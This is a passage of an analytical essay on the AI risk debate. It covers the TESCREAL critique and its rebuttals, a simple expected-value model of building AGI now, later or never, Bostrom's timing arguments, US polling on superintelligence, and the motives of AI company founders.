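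Ozy Brennan, who mostly defends the people Torres attacks, still agrees that there is something to find. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, lists four assumptions that Yudkowsky and Andreessen have in common:

- Human minds are not special or unique.
- The future is going to get very strange very quickly.
- AI is one of the technologies that will matter most to how the future goes.
- Intelligences descended from humanity can and should spread across the stars.

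Only the last of these is about what people should want, so someone could accept the other three and still conclude that humanity should not pursue AGI.

Brennan compares the two men to Republicans and Democrats, who would look very alike to a medieval peasant because both think citizens should choose their leaders and be allowed to criticize them. The two parties still disagree about important things. Shared assumptions are worth pointing out to an outsider who has never heard of them, but they don't show that the remaining disagreement is small.

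### Needing a belief, holding it and taking it for granted

Brennan also complains that Torres rarely separates what people believe from the premises of the conversations they are having. The idea that the debate "assumes" a utopia could mean three different things. An argument about AI might logically depend on the utopian endpoint. The people making the argument might happen to believe in that endpoint. Or the conversation might take the endpoint for granted, so that someone who rejects it has trouble taking part.

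A person can hold a belief that their argument doesn't depend on. A doctor who believes in heaven may warn a patient about smoking, and the warning is just as good for a patient who is an atheist. Similarly, Yudkowsky's hopes for the galaxy don't show whether his argument for a halt depends on them. To find out, one has to remove the hopes and see whether the conclusion still follows. We can learn what Yudkowsky believes from his writings, but what a conversation takes for granted is harder to observe. Philosophers of language have a test for it.

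### What the famous sentences presuppose

A presupposition is something that both an assertion and its denial take for granted. "The company has stopped testing its chatbot on children" and "The company has not stopped testing its chatbot on children" both presuppose that the company used to do so. A listener who thinks it never did can't simply say yes or no, and has to interrupt to object to the wording.

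In the 1970s, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker developed an influential account of presupposing as something speakers do. Speakers rely on a common ground, which is what everyone in the conversation accepts for its purposes and expects the others to accept. People can accept something in this sense without believing it. A campaigner who tells a minister "of course we all want the benefits of AGI" puts those benefits into the common ground unless somebody objects, and people who privately doubt them may let the remark pass to get on with the meeting. A group can therefore take a utopia for granted even if half its members don't believe in one.

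By this test, the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does not presuppose that technology should lead to utopia. To deny it is to say that somebody could build superintelligence and at least one person would live. Both the title and its denial presuppose that "it" refers to something definite enough to build, which Narayanan and Kapoor dispute when they call superintelligence incoherent. But someone who hopes that nothing will ever change could assert either one, because neither implies anything about a glorious future.

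Andreessen's sentence about murder, by contrast, presupposes a large benefit. It refers to "deaths that were preventable by the AI that was prevented from existing". An opponent who replies that such deaths are not murder has granted that there will be such deaths and such an AI. It would be better to challenge the description, for example by asking which deaths he means and how he knows that AI would have prevented them. The presupposed benefit falls short of utopia, since a world without car crashes or cancer could still have many other problems.

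The extinction-risk camp's own vocabulary carries more assumptions than the book's title does. Bostrom's 2003 definition of existential risk covers not only extinction but also lasting damage to the "potential" of intelligent life. Both the claim that AI will destroy humanity's potential and the denial of that claim presuppose that humanity has a potential to fulfil. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Torres quotes, thinks that keeping humanity forever as it is now might squander most of that potential. On that view, a contented world that never changed could count as a kind of failure, which would surprise many people who sign statements about existential risk. The word "extinction" doesn't carry these assumptions, and its use in the one-sentence statement of May 2023 may have made the statement easier to sign for people with no interest in settling other galaxies.

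Metaphors can also introduce assumptions, as Amodei's comparison with adolescence does. A panel on how to "get AGI right" starts from the assumption that somebody will build it.

An agenda can also leave people out, even when no single sentence does. Farrell describes how the British government's AI summit of November 2023 focused on existential risk and AI's transformative promise, while other questions went to a sideshow that organizers called the AI Fringe. The technology writer Rachel Coldicutt organized a "Fringe of the Fringe" for topics left off the main agenda, such as communities, transparency and power. The claim about the conversation was largely true of events like that summit. It is much less true of the American debate in late 2026, in which unions and churches have endorsed their own declaration and a senator has introduced a bill to ban superintelligence for the sake of workers.

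### Building AGI now, later or never

A small model makes it easier to see which arguments logically need the endpoint. Suppose a government can let developers build AGI now, make them wait, or forbid it for good. U is the value of success, measured as the improvement over life without AGI. L is the loss if AGI causes a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is p if developers build now and q if they build after a delay. Waiting has a cost as well, because some people will die before the benefits arrive, and s is the expected size of that cost as a share of U. The choices are then worth:

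- Now = (1 − p)U − pL
- Later = (1 − q − s)U − qL
- Never = 0

Suppose everything people have today is worth L = 100, and success would bring a benefit worth U. The risk of losing L is 20% if we build now and 5% if we wait, but waiting reduces the expected benefit by 0.2U. Building now is then worth 0.8U − 20, and building later is worth 0.75U − 5. If U is below about 6.7, both values are negative and it is best never to build. If U is between about 6.7 and 300, it is best to wait. Building now is best only if U is above 300, which is more than three times the value of everything people have today.

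Subtracting one line from the other gives a general expression for the advantage of building now over building later, (s − (p − q))U − (p − q)L, where p − q is the risk that the delay removes. If s is smaller than p − q, the expression is negative however large U is. Describing a more wonderful future is therefore not enough to justify haste. Anyone arguing for haste has to show that waiting would lose a good deal of that future or would reduce the risk only slightly. The results are very sensitive to s, as the table shows with the other numbers held fixed.

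| Cost of waiting, as a share of the benefit (s) | Never build if U is below | Build now if U is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.9 | No value is high enough |
| 16% | 6.3 | 1,500 |
| 20% | 6.7 | 300 |
| 50% | 11.1 | 43 |

The case for never building AGI doesn't assume that technology should lead to utopia. It gets stronger as the expected benefit shrinks. Someone who thinks AGI would only bring slightly better office software has no reason to accept even a 5% chance of catastrophe.

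Accelerationists also don't need to assume a utopia if they believe there is no danger. If p and q are both zero, any benefit is a reason to build now, and Andreessen thinks the danger is imaginary. People who admit a serious risk and want to build anyway most need the benefit to be very large. This fairly describes the heads of the leading AI companies, who also write the most lyrical essays about curing disease. If all the laboratories could agree to stop, Amodei's reply about less careful rivals would not justify them all in going ahead.

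### What waiting costs

The size of s depends on whose future counts, and Bostrom has worked out both extremes. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) imagined humanity settling the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies with about ten trillion stars. If each star could support ten billion people, every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion possible lives. Bostrom still concluded that safety matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of a few decades loses a minute share of what is possible, whereas extinction loses everything. He estimated that lowering existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

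In the model, that means one year's delay would lose about a billionth of U. A ten-year pause would be worth having if it reduced the risk of catastrophe by more than one in a hundred million. Belief in the grandest possible utopia is thus a reason for extreme patience, at least for someone who cares as much about possible people as about actual ones. A longtermist could think the danger from AGI was tiny and still want to wait, which is a problem for Torres's picture of a family dispute only about the size of the risk.

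The 2003 paper noted that the answer changes for people who care mainly about those already alive, because those people have to live long enough to benefit. Bostrom (2026) develops this point in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, rather than to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and if nobody builds superintelligence, he writes, everyone now alive will die anyway.

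His simplest calculation gives the average person 40 more years of life without superintelligence. With it, medicine might keep everybody as healthy as a 20-year-old, and at that death rate people would live for about 1,400 years. Launching at once then raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the chance that everybody dies immediately, so the cut-off for x is about 97%. This is the same calculation as the choice between now and never in the model above, with L at 40 years and U at 1,360. The cut-off is high mainly because U is so large. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the cut-off would fall to 33%.

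Few people would accept a 97% chance of death on these terms, and Bostrom doesn't tell them to. In the rest of the paper, he considers delaying the launch while safety research lowers the risk. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay under his basic formula is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best delay is a little over nine years. An early launch is better when safety progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the work is soon done. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards AGI and then perhaps pause briefly before releasing it. Binder's earlier *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who wanted to survive should accept a higher risk.

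Bostrom's simplification overstates how many people would die during a short delay. To get an average of 40 remaining years of life, he assumes that one person in forty dies each year, which would mean 200 million deaths a year in a world of 8 billion. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year. Because most people die old, far fewer would die in the first years of a delay than a constant rate implies. Under his assumption, about 20% of the people now alive would die over nine years, which happens to match the s of 20% in the worked example. At today's rate, about 7% would die. If s is 7% and the delay cuts the risk by 15 percentage points, waiting is better at any value of U, even for someone who cares only about people already living.

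The average also obscures a conflict between old and young. A woman of 85 would lose nearly everything from a nine-year delay, while her granddaughter would lose very little. Bostrom accepts this and concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. He rejects the view that about seventy years is a full life and more would add little. Anyone who holds that view has a smaller U and should be willing to wait much longer. Some evidence supports Bostrom. In one study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. They still wanted the time, but their answers about a single year are weak evidence that they would want a thousand more.

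In the discussion beneath the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, other readers objected that its calculations leave out ordinary people's concern for their children's lives and for the world's survival. A reply, apparently from Bostrom, said that the paper explores one moral consideration and that he would not endorse it as the whole truth. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but chief executives who quote the paper will probably omit this qualification.

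Bostrom's paper lists becoming permanent as one of the ways a pause might go wrong, which shows how much the endpoint matters to him. Someone who puts U below 6.7 would consider a permanent pause a success.

### Who believes in the endpoint

Several of the best-known people in the extinction-risk camp do assume that technology should lead to utopia. In 2022 Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, who works at Yudkowsky's research institute, published a post titled "Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient". When someone on Twitter asked for a kind of accelerationism that covered everything except nuclear weapons, bioweapons, AI-enabled warfare and authoritarian surveillance, Bensinger replied that the name for it was "doomer", according to Truthdig. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days in November 2023, called himself a doomer and also an accelerationist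 about "literally everything" except human-level AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty with no end date, but Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. He adds that the online material for their book suggests using genetic engineering to make some humans much more intelligent, so that those people could manage the transition. In the model, Yudkowsky and Soares have an enormous U, a p close to 1 and a q that falls very slowly. For several decades their policy would look exactly like a permanent ban, so they and Bernie Sanders could support the same treaty until somebody announced that the alignment problem was solved.

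AI Impacts is right about a group of people who have had great influence on the field, but its description doesn't fit everyone who gives the same warning. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom is also very worried about AI, and he finds Bostrom's 2026 paper abhorrent because he reads it as an argument for rushing. Haggstrom, who is 58, writes in *Full speed ahead* that he would like to reach 65 without dying in an AI apocalypse, which is a much more modest hope than utopia.

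Torres is an even better example. According to Brennan, Torres has written that if advanced technology continues to develop at the current rate, a global catastrophe is almost certainly "a matter of when rather than if", and supports a possibly permanent moratorium on AI research. So the leading critic of techno-utopian doomers shares their fear of disaster and wants AI research to stop, without wanting the future that doomers supposedly need to want to reach that conclusion. Brennan fairly objects that Torres says too little about what would happen to premature babies and other people whose lives depend on technology, which amounts to saying that Torres has set U too low.

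The remaining camps reject the shared belief at different points, which the four questions from AI Impacts help identify. Catholics have a long-term goal that isn't technological, and the Vatican's note on AI warns against worshipping things people have made. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna see the obstacles as social. An understaffed clinic, for example, needs staff. Sanders might like the abundance but object to who would own it. Narayanan and Kapoor can welcome large benefits from AI while denying that superintelligence is a sensible way to think about where those benefits will come from. All of them can disagree with Andreessen without first settling how hard alignment is.

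### Whether the public wants superintelligence

Most Americans don't seem to want companies to build superintelligence, at least not soon. In late September 2026, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters about superintelligent AI, which it defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). Fifty-eight percent opposed companies building it, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

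Campaigners' polls find more opposition, partly because of how they word the question. In the Future of Life Institute's survey of 2,000 adults, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. The 64% combines people who would wait with people who would refuse, though the two groups differ on whether technology should lead to utopia. The institute reports these groups separately for "expert-level" AI, with 40% wanting to halt development until it is proven safe and 17% never wanting to allow it. If opinion about superhuman AI divides in a similar way, most of the opposition is conditional.

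The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, a June 2026 survey from another advocacy group, found that 82% of likely voters wanted companies to hold off on smarter-than-human AI until they had demonstrated control over it. The survey used an agree-or-disagree question, a form that tends to produce agreement. Because of the word "until", people who never want superintelligence and people who would welcome it soon, once companies had demonstrated control, could both agree.

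When pollsters offer a choice of speeds, more people choose slowing down than stopping. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found the same that September. Yet Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported large support in the same month for Sanders and Casar's much stricter bill. Both results can be true, because people may support a strict bill when it's the only restraint offered but choose something milder from a list. The figures for a ban are best read as a demand for restraint, and they don't show how many people would refuse a superintelligence that worked.

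Very few Americans think AI is advancing too slowly. In February, 63% thought it was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). By October, after a summer of alarming news, 64% thought it was too fast, according to the AP-NORC poll covered in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The two polls may have worded the question differently, but there is no sign here that the public waited for the companies' warnings before forming an opinion.

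People can also oppose the speed of AI development without rejecting the endpoint. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a 2023 national survey and found that people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing it down or banning advanced systems. People who trusted the government were also more likely to support these measures, while people who trusted AI companies were less likely to. Someone could hold any of these views and still want a world without disease. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, the most popular reasons for developing advanced AI were solving great social and scientific problems and creating abundance, which is more or less what Andreessen promises. The most popular reasons against developing it were extinction, human enfeeblement and concentrated power.

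Two academic surveys from 2026 give a better idea of how people feel about where AI might lead. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that only 17% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade, while 42% expected a negative one. But in a University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey, 66% agreed that using AI in science and technology would let humanity push beyond its current limits, and 49.5% disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits. Many of the Wisconsin respondents seem open to AI changing what humanity can do, though their answers don't amount to support for colonizing the Virgo Supercluster.

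## The claim that one ideology drives the AI industry

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argued in "The TESCREAL Bundle" (First Monday, April 2024) that seven movements amount to one ideology with roots in eugenics, and that this ideology drives the race to build AGI. They think the founders and funders of the leading AI companies acted on a hope for utopia.

The acronym began as a convenience. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres wrote that the pair had traded "a messy list of words for a single clunky term". The letters follow roughly the order in which the movements appeared:

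- **Transhumanism** holds that people should use technology to enhance themselves, for example with much longer lives or new senses.
- **Extropianism** holds that people should settle space and create or become many kinds of "posthuman" mind.
- **Singularitarianism** is the belief that superhuman AI will arrive fairly soon, usually with the hope of helping it along.
- **Cosmism**, in its modern form, expects humans to merge with technology and spread through the universe. Brennan considers it a near-synonym for extropianism.
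- **Rationalism** here means the community around Yudkowsky's web forum LessWrong, whose members try to reason and decide better.
- **Effective altruism** tries to use reason and evidence to do as much good as possible.
- **Longtermism** holds that our effect on the distant future is one of the most important considerations in ethics.

Rationalism and effective altruism are mainly methods, and someone could practise either while expecting nothing remarkable from AI.

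It is unclear how many of the seven ideologies a person has to accept to count as a "TESCREAList". In 2023 Torres defined the term as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, but Torres and Gebru have also used it for people who seem to endorse any of it. When Yoshua Bengio wrote about "rogue AI" that year and cited Nick Bostrom, Gebru tweeted that Bengio had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the bundle (People of Color in Tech, 2023). Citing Bostrom is weak evidence that Bengio shares the bundle's goals, such as colonizing galaxies.

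Gebru and Torres make separate claims about the movements' ancestry, membership, vision of the future, danger to people now, and role in starting the AGI race. A reader can accept some of these without accepting the rest.

### Descent from eugenics

The claim about ancestry starts from an established fact. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was an outspoken eugenicist, as Religion News Service notes in *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026). *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarizes the history that follows in Gebru and Torres's paper. The first wave of eugenicists tried to improve the "human stock" by controlling who had children. A second wave arose in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to offer improvements within a single generation. Gebru and Torres treat the seven movements as the prime example of this second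 wave.

They also argue that old attitudes survived, pointing to a preoccupation with IQ and to support for Charles Murray, whose work on race and intelligence they consider racist. Another example is an email Bostrom sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996, which called Black people less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He apologized for the email and repudiated it in 2023.

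All this is good evidence about some influential people, but the evidence of descent is weaker for the later movements. Globaia, in a digest of the paper, dates the word "transhumanism" to 1957 and the movement to the late 1980s, a gap of about thirty years that any claim of descent has to explain. Effective altruists draw at least as much on the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that rich people should give far more to famine relief. Transhumanists also say that adults should choose enhancements for themselves, whereas governments sterilized people by force in the name of eugenics. It is fair to ask whether that choice would stay free in a society that prized enhancement, but Huxley's biography isn't evidence either way.

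The argument from ancestry can also be used against the critics who make it. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the critics' own rhetoric about millenarianism to theological arguments of the early and middle twentieth century. If a dubious origin were enough to refute a belief, Gebru and Torres would have to defend their own sources too.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) applies the thesis to anti-Black racism and draws a more testable claim from it. The paper argues that AI companies' safety rules do not include harms to Black and other marginalized people among the conditions that require the companies to act. Anyone can check this by reading the rules, and an omission would matter even if Huxley had influenced nobody at the companies.

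### Who belongs and what they want

Bostrom is also the best example of overlapping membership in the TESCREAL movements, and Gebru and Torres cited him as an example in a live discussion that Truthdig transcribed as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*. He spent time among the Extropians, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and wrote papers that longtermists still rely on. Yudkowsky also belongs to several of the movements.

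The overlap is less consistent further from the centre. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said in 2024, "I've never in my life met a cosmist". Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, writing in 2023 for a think tank that favours both human enhancement and left-wing politics, called the thesis a conspiracy theory. They objected that it joins philosophies with incompatible tenets and ignores the progressive wing of each. Brennan similarly argues that many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism or extropianism, and that Torres writes as if believing one idea meant believing the rest.

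A utopian vision of posthumans spread across the universe supposedly unites the bundle. Torres thinks that even the best version of this future would end with humanity "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated". Brennan finds this absurd as a description of Yudkowsky, who Brennan says is one of the most "anti-death people" they have ever met. Torres and Brennan partly disagree about what counts as survival. If a computer ran a copy of Brennan's memories, personality and preferences, Brennan would regard the copy as Brennan. Torres would not, and so believes that uploading everyone would kill everyone, even if the plan's supporters meant well.

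Torres also puts effective accelerationism in the bundle, although it has no letter in the acronym and its founders meant it partly to mock effective altruism. On an early website, the movement declared "no affinity for biological humans". Including it makes sense if the aim is to describe a shared dream. But it makes the claim about causes harder to defend, because an ideology that includes both calls to shut down AI development and calls to let it proceed unrestrained can't by itself explain why anyone sped up.

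### Danger to people alive now

Engineers can test a program that looks for tumours in scans because they know what it is for. Nobody can write a complete list of tests for a system meant to do any task, so Gebru and Torres regard the pursuit of such systems as inherently unsafe. They also object to the energy that large models use, the treatment of the workers who help build them, and how easily a company can call itself an "AI safety" organization while selling unsafe products.

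Most of these harms would be just as bad if the builders wanted only money. This makes the complaint stronger, because it holds even if the rest of the thesis is wrong, but it also means the harms are not evidence of an ideology.

The danger that does depend on ideology comes from comparing the number of people alive with the number who might live in the future. In *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, Boucher and McAvan cite a figure of 10⁵⁸ possible digital lives from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The roughly 10¹⁰ people who will be alive in the middle of this century are one part in 10⁴⁸ of that number, and Boucher and McAvan call the implications "genocidal".

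Brennan replies that almost nobody in these movements acts on such calculations. Their philosophers treat the idea of killing four people for a minuscule reduction in existential risk as a paradox to be solved. Members talk about "getting off the crazy train", meaning that they stop following an argument when it leads to a monstrous conclusion. Brennan admits that it is hard to find a principled place to stop, which leaves some cause for concern because people in these movements have billions of dollars to spend.

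In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's compound in San Francisco. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old who, according to Religion News Service, had described himself as an "AI safetyist" and cited Yudkowsky's influence. His parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness. Yudkowsky and most others who campaign for AI safety denounced the attack. Torres has long asked what would be "off the table" for people who think paradise is at stake. The attack makes that question somewhat more pressing, but one defendant is weak evidence of what a whole movement teaches.

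### Whether the dispute over priorities is factual

Torres fears that longtermists will neglect climate change. Brennan answers that the philosophy hardly matters here, because the two sides disagree about facts. Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change causes human extinction at one in a thousand. A longtermist who took that figure seriously and saw no larger threat would have to consider temporarily banning aeroplanes. Brennan says longtermists don't campaign for this because they think AI is more likely to kill everyone. If Torres agreed with them about that, Brennan argues, Torres would presumably care more about AI than the climate too.

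Brennan is right about two dangers of the same kind. If AI and climate change could each cause extinction, counting future generations multiplies both losses by the same amount, and the likelier danger still comes first. But when one of the choices is an ordinary harm, counting future generations can change which comes first, even though the facts stay the same. Suppose one programme would lower the risk of extinction by one in a million, and another would save 100,000 people from malaria. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the first programme saves 8,000 lives on average, far fewer than the second. If a trillion future people also count, it saves about a million, ten times as many as the malaria programme.

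When the risk is large, the case for reducing it again does not depend on longtermism. A programme that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a thousand would save 8 million of today's people on average. Most people who worry about AI think the danger is large and near, so Brennan's answer works for them. It works less well for a funder who thinks the danger is tiny and pays to reduce it anyway. Brennan points out that big effective altruist funders such as Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, divide their money between present and future people, which limits how much calculations about future people can affect their spending.

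### How scholars and others have received the thesis

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the thesis is "highly polemical" and leaves out parts of AI's history that don't fit. He blamed the lack of serious engagement with it on Gebru and Torres, who he said use social media to attack anyone who disagrees with them. Torres replied that the term is new, that scholars increasingly use it, and that a movement so dangerous and "often racist" gives people good reason to be upset. This is a reasonable defence of the tone, but it doesn't answer Lazar's objection about the omitted history.

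Torres is right that the term has spread, sometimes to unexpected places. In *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley's New Faith*, Sammons (2026) writes in a Catholic magazine that the movement amounts to a new religion that apes Catholicism. The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the Intelligence Age* (2026), an essay in a forum for scholars of religion, reads the repeated "we believe" of Andreessen's manifesto as a creed. Torres traces the faith to twentieth-century atheists whose lives lacked the meaning that religion had provided. Brennan answers that atheists have looked for meaning in improving the world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and sees nothing sinister in it. The term's popularity shows that many people find it useful, but not that it identifies the cause of anything.

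*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) reports that some critics also say the ideology undermines the legitimacy of alignment research. This is an argument from motive, and it would need separate support even if every historical claim in the thesis were true.

### Two books on belief and power

In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker, a science journalist trained in astrophysics, argues that technology billionaires believe in salvation through technology, a creed that reduces every problem to a technical one, suits their businesses and promises an escape from all limits. His strongest arguments are about physics. He points out that Mars has poisonous soil, little air and too much radiation, and that Earth was a better place to live even just after the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute had already answered similar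 criticism in 2024, arguing that billionaires with science-fiction dreams have done a great deal for society. Both men could be right, since people can develop useful rockets while pursuing an impossible dream. Becker's physics also doesn't settle whether the dream motivates anyone, because people often act on false beliefs.

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, from the same year, deals more directly with the decisions themselves. Hao, a journalist who first reported from inside OpenAI in 2019, drew on about 300 interviews and compares the AI companies to colonial empires that took land and labour in the name of civilization. She met employees who sincerely believed in AGI, but she also argues that OpenAI's mission is a formula for gaining power. In her account, the mission attracts talent, justifies gathering money and removing obstacles, and is vague enough to be reinterpreted as the company's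 needs change.

The blogger Andy Masley found that Hao had greatly overstated the water use of a planned Google data centre in Chile. The mistake came from a confusion of units, and she corrected it. The mistake weakens her account of environmental harm much more than her account of OpenAI, which uses different sources.

Other researchers put more weight on what talk of AGI does for a company than on what its leaders believe. Their accounts do not depend on founders wanting to settle other galaxies. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) argues that presenting AGI as the next age of history makes the choices of particular firms and investors look like something nobody chose. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) similarly lists longtermist ethics among the things that give developers a public platform. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) argues that the executives' core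 belief is that technical solutions are superior, and finds that longtermism can either strengthen that belief or supply reasons to criticize it.

### What the founders believed and did

Torres makes the strongest version of the causal claim in *TESCREAL*, an encyclopedia entry. Torres, who opposes the movement, says its members believe that utopia is probably impossible without AGI, so humanity must build AGI as quickly as it can while keeping control. Torres concludes from this that the race to build AGI "emerged to fulfill the cosmic mission of realizing utopia". The description doesn't fit Bostrom, who in 2003 drew nearly the opposite conclusion about speed from the same vision. The *First Monday* paper is more careful and accepts that many people who work on AGI don't hold these views.

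If an ideology drove the decisions of AI leaders, they should have held it before there was much to gain, expressed it in private, and sometimes turned down profit because of it. Companies whose leaders never held it should also behave differently. Leaders who used it only to justify decisions they made for other reasons would take it up after the money arrived, express it mostly in public, and never lose anything by it.

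The timing of DeepMind's founding fits the claim. When Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started the company in 2010, most investors thought AGI was a fantasy, and no government was racing to build it. Legg had been on the Extropians' mailing list, and he told a LessWrong interviewer in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. The founders met Peter Thiel, an early backer, through Yudkowsky's circle. Boucher and McAvan document that Hassabis has called Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, about a civilization run by benevolent superintelligences, "formative" and "the best picture of a post-AGI future". They see the novels as ready-made justifications for what technology leaders do, but reject the idea that fiction strictly determines it.

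Scientific ambition could have led Hassabis, a chess prodigy and neuroscientist, to the same goal. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart note in *Unsocial Intelligence* that dreams of machines rivalling human intelligence have shaped AI research since it began. In 1955, two years before Huxley popularized the term "transhumanism", the scientists who proposed the field's founding workshop at Dartmouth College conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. Lazar says the thesis leaves out this sort of history. The movements' clearest contribution to DeepMind was to introduce it to people willing to fund the idea when few others were.

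Private documents from OpenAI show both belief and self-interest among its founders. Altman has said that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision" to start the company. In private emails that Elon Musk's lawsuit made public, Altman told Musk in 2015 that since nobody could stop AI, someone other than Google should build it first, and two years later Ilya Sutskever worried about an "AGI dictatorship". Employees told The Atlantic, in interviews that Gravestein quotes, that Sutskever also behaved like a spiritual leader at work. But the lawsuit also made public a 2017 diary in which another founder, Greg Brockman, asked himself what would take him to a billion dollars.

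When OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. It is less clear than either side tends to admit whether money outweighed mission. Many employees stood to gain from a lucrative share sale, which suggests a financial motive, but many may simply have preferred Altman, and the board said it had acted because he was not candid with it.

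Torres calls Anthropic "essentially an EA company". Many of its founders had ties to effective altruism, and so did early backers. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, joined the company in 2025. She told Wired that year that she didn't identify with the term "effective altruism". The company's actions are more informative than its president's description of herself. In the summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT, Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot Claude and held it back, partly because it feared setting off a race. It probably gave up the early lead in a huge market by doing so, and the pursuit of profit can't easily explain that choice. In July 2025, though, Dario Amodei told staff in a leaked memo that Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states. He wrote that the principle that no bad person should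 ever benefit from the company's success was a difficult one "to run a business on".

Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese company DeepSeek with money from a hedge fund, has no known connection with the Californian movements, but he also aims to build AGI. He told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2023 that he was motivated more by curiosity than by any business case. Mark Zuckerberg announced in January 2024 that Meta would pursue AGI, more than a year after ChatGPT had revealed the market for it. Chinese and American officials now have their own reasons to want their country ahead, which they did not have when DeepMind began. These companies and governments would probably continue even if every transhumanist changed their mind. The seven movements helped determine who first pursued AGI and how early they started, but they explain much less about why it now attracts hundreds of billions of dollars.

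## What a speaker's motives show about AI risk

The people who founded the AI companies had mixed motives, and so do their critics. Many participants in the debate treat a speaker's motives as evidence about AI itself. For example, they might conclude that Dario Amodei warns of disaster because he is selling something, or that Marc Andreessen sees no danger because he is protecting his investments. People can use motives to cast doubt on speakers in every camp, so anyone who accepted all such arguments would have to doubt everyone.

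### Lying, interests, ideology and motivated reasoning

Suppose the head of an AI company says that superintelligence could kill everyone. She might be lying, meaning she doesn't believe it. She might have a conflict of interest, meaning she gains if people believe her, though she may still be honest and right. She might sincerely hold an ideology that she would keep even if it cost her money. Or she might be engaged in motivated reasoning, weighing the evidence to reach the conclusion she wants, often without noticing.

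The psychologist Ziva Kunda gave the standard account of motivated reasoning in 1990. She argued that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can put together a justification that seems reasonable, so their wishes affect their beliefs indirectly, by influencing which memories they search and how strictly they judge the evidence. In one of her experiments, women who drank a lot of coffee were less convinced than other women by an article saying that caffeine endangered women's health. Among men, whom the article didn't threaten, coffee drinking made no such difference.

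People may also reason to protect their place in a group, which the legal scholar Dan Kahan calls identity-protective cognition. One person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but a person can lose friends for holding the wrong one. Kahan and his colleagues asked about 1,100 Americans to interpret a small table of numbers. When the numbers were about a skin cream, people who were good with figures usually did better. When the same numbers were about gun control, people did better if the right answer suited their politics, and the gap between liberals and conservatives was widest among those who were best with figures. Later replications have had mixed results on whether skill with figures widens the gap. At the least, technical skill does not guarantee freedom from bias, which matters in the AI debate because nearly every well-known expert now belongs to a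 camp.

Each of these accusations needs different evidence. Private emails can expose a lie, and a list of shareholders can establish a conflict of interest. Old writings can show whether somebody held an ideology before they could profit from it. Motivated reasoning is the hardest to prove, because the person sincerely believes the conclusion. The best sign of it is a double standard, such as demanding proof of unwelcome claims while accepting welcome ones based on rumour.

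### Warnings as advertising

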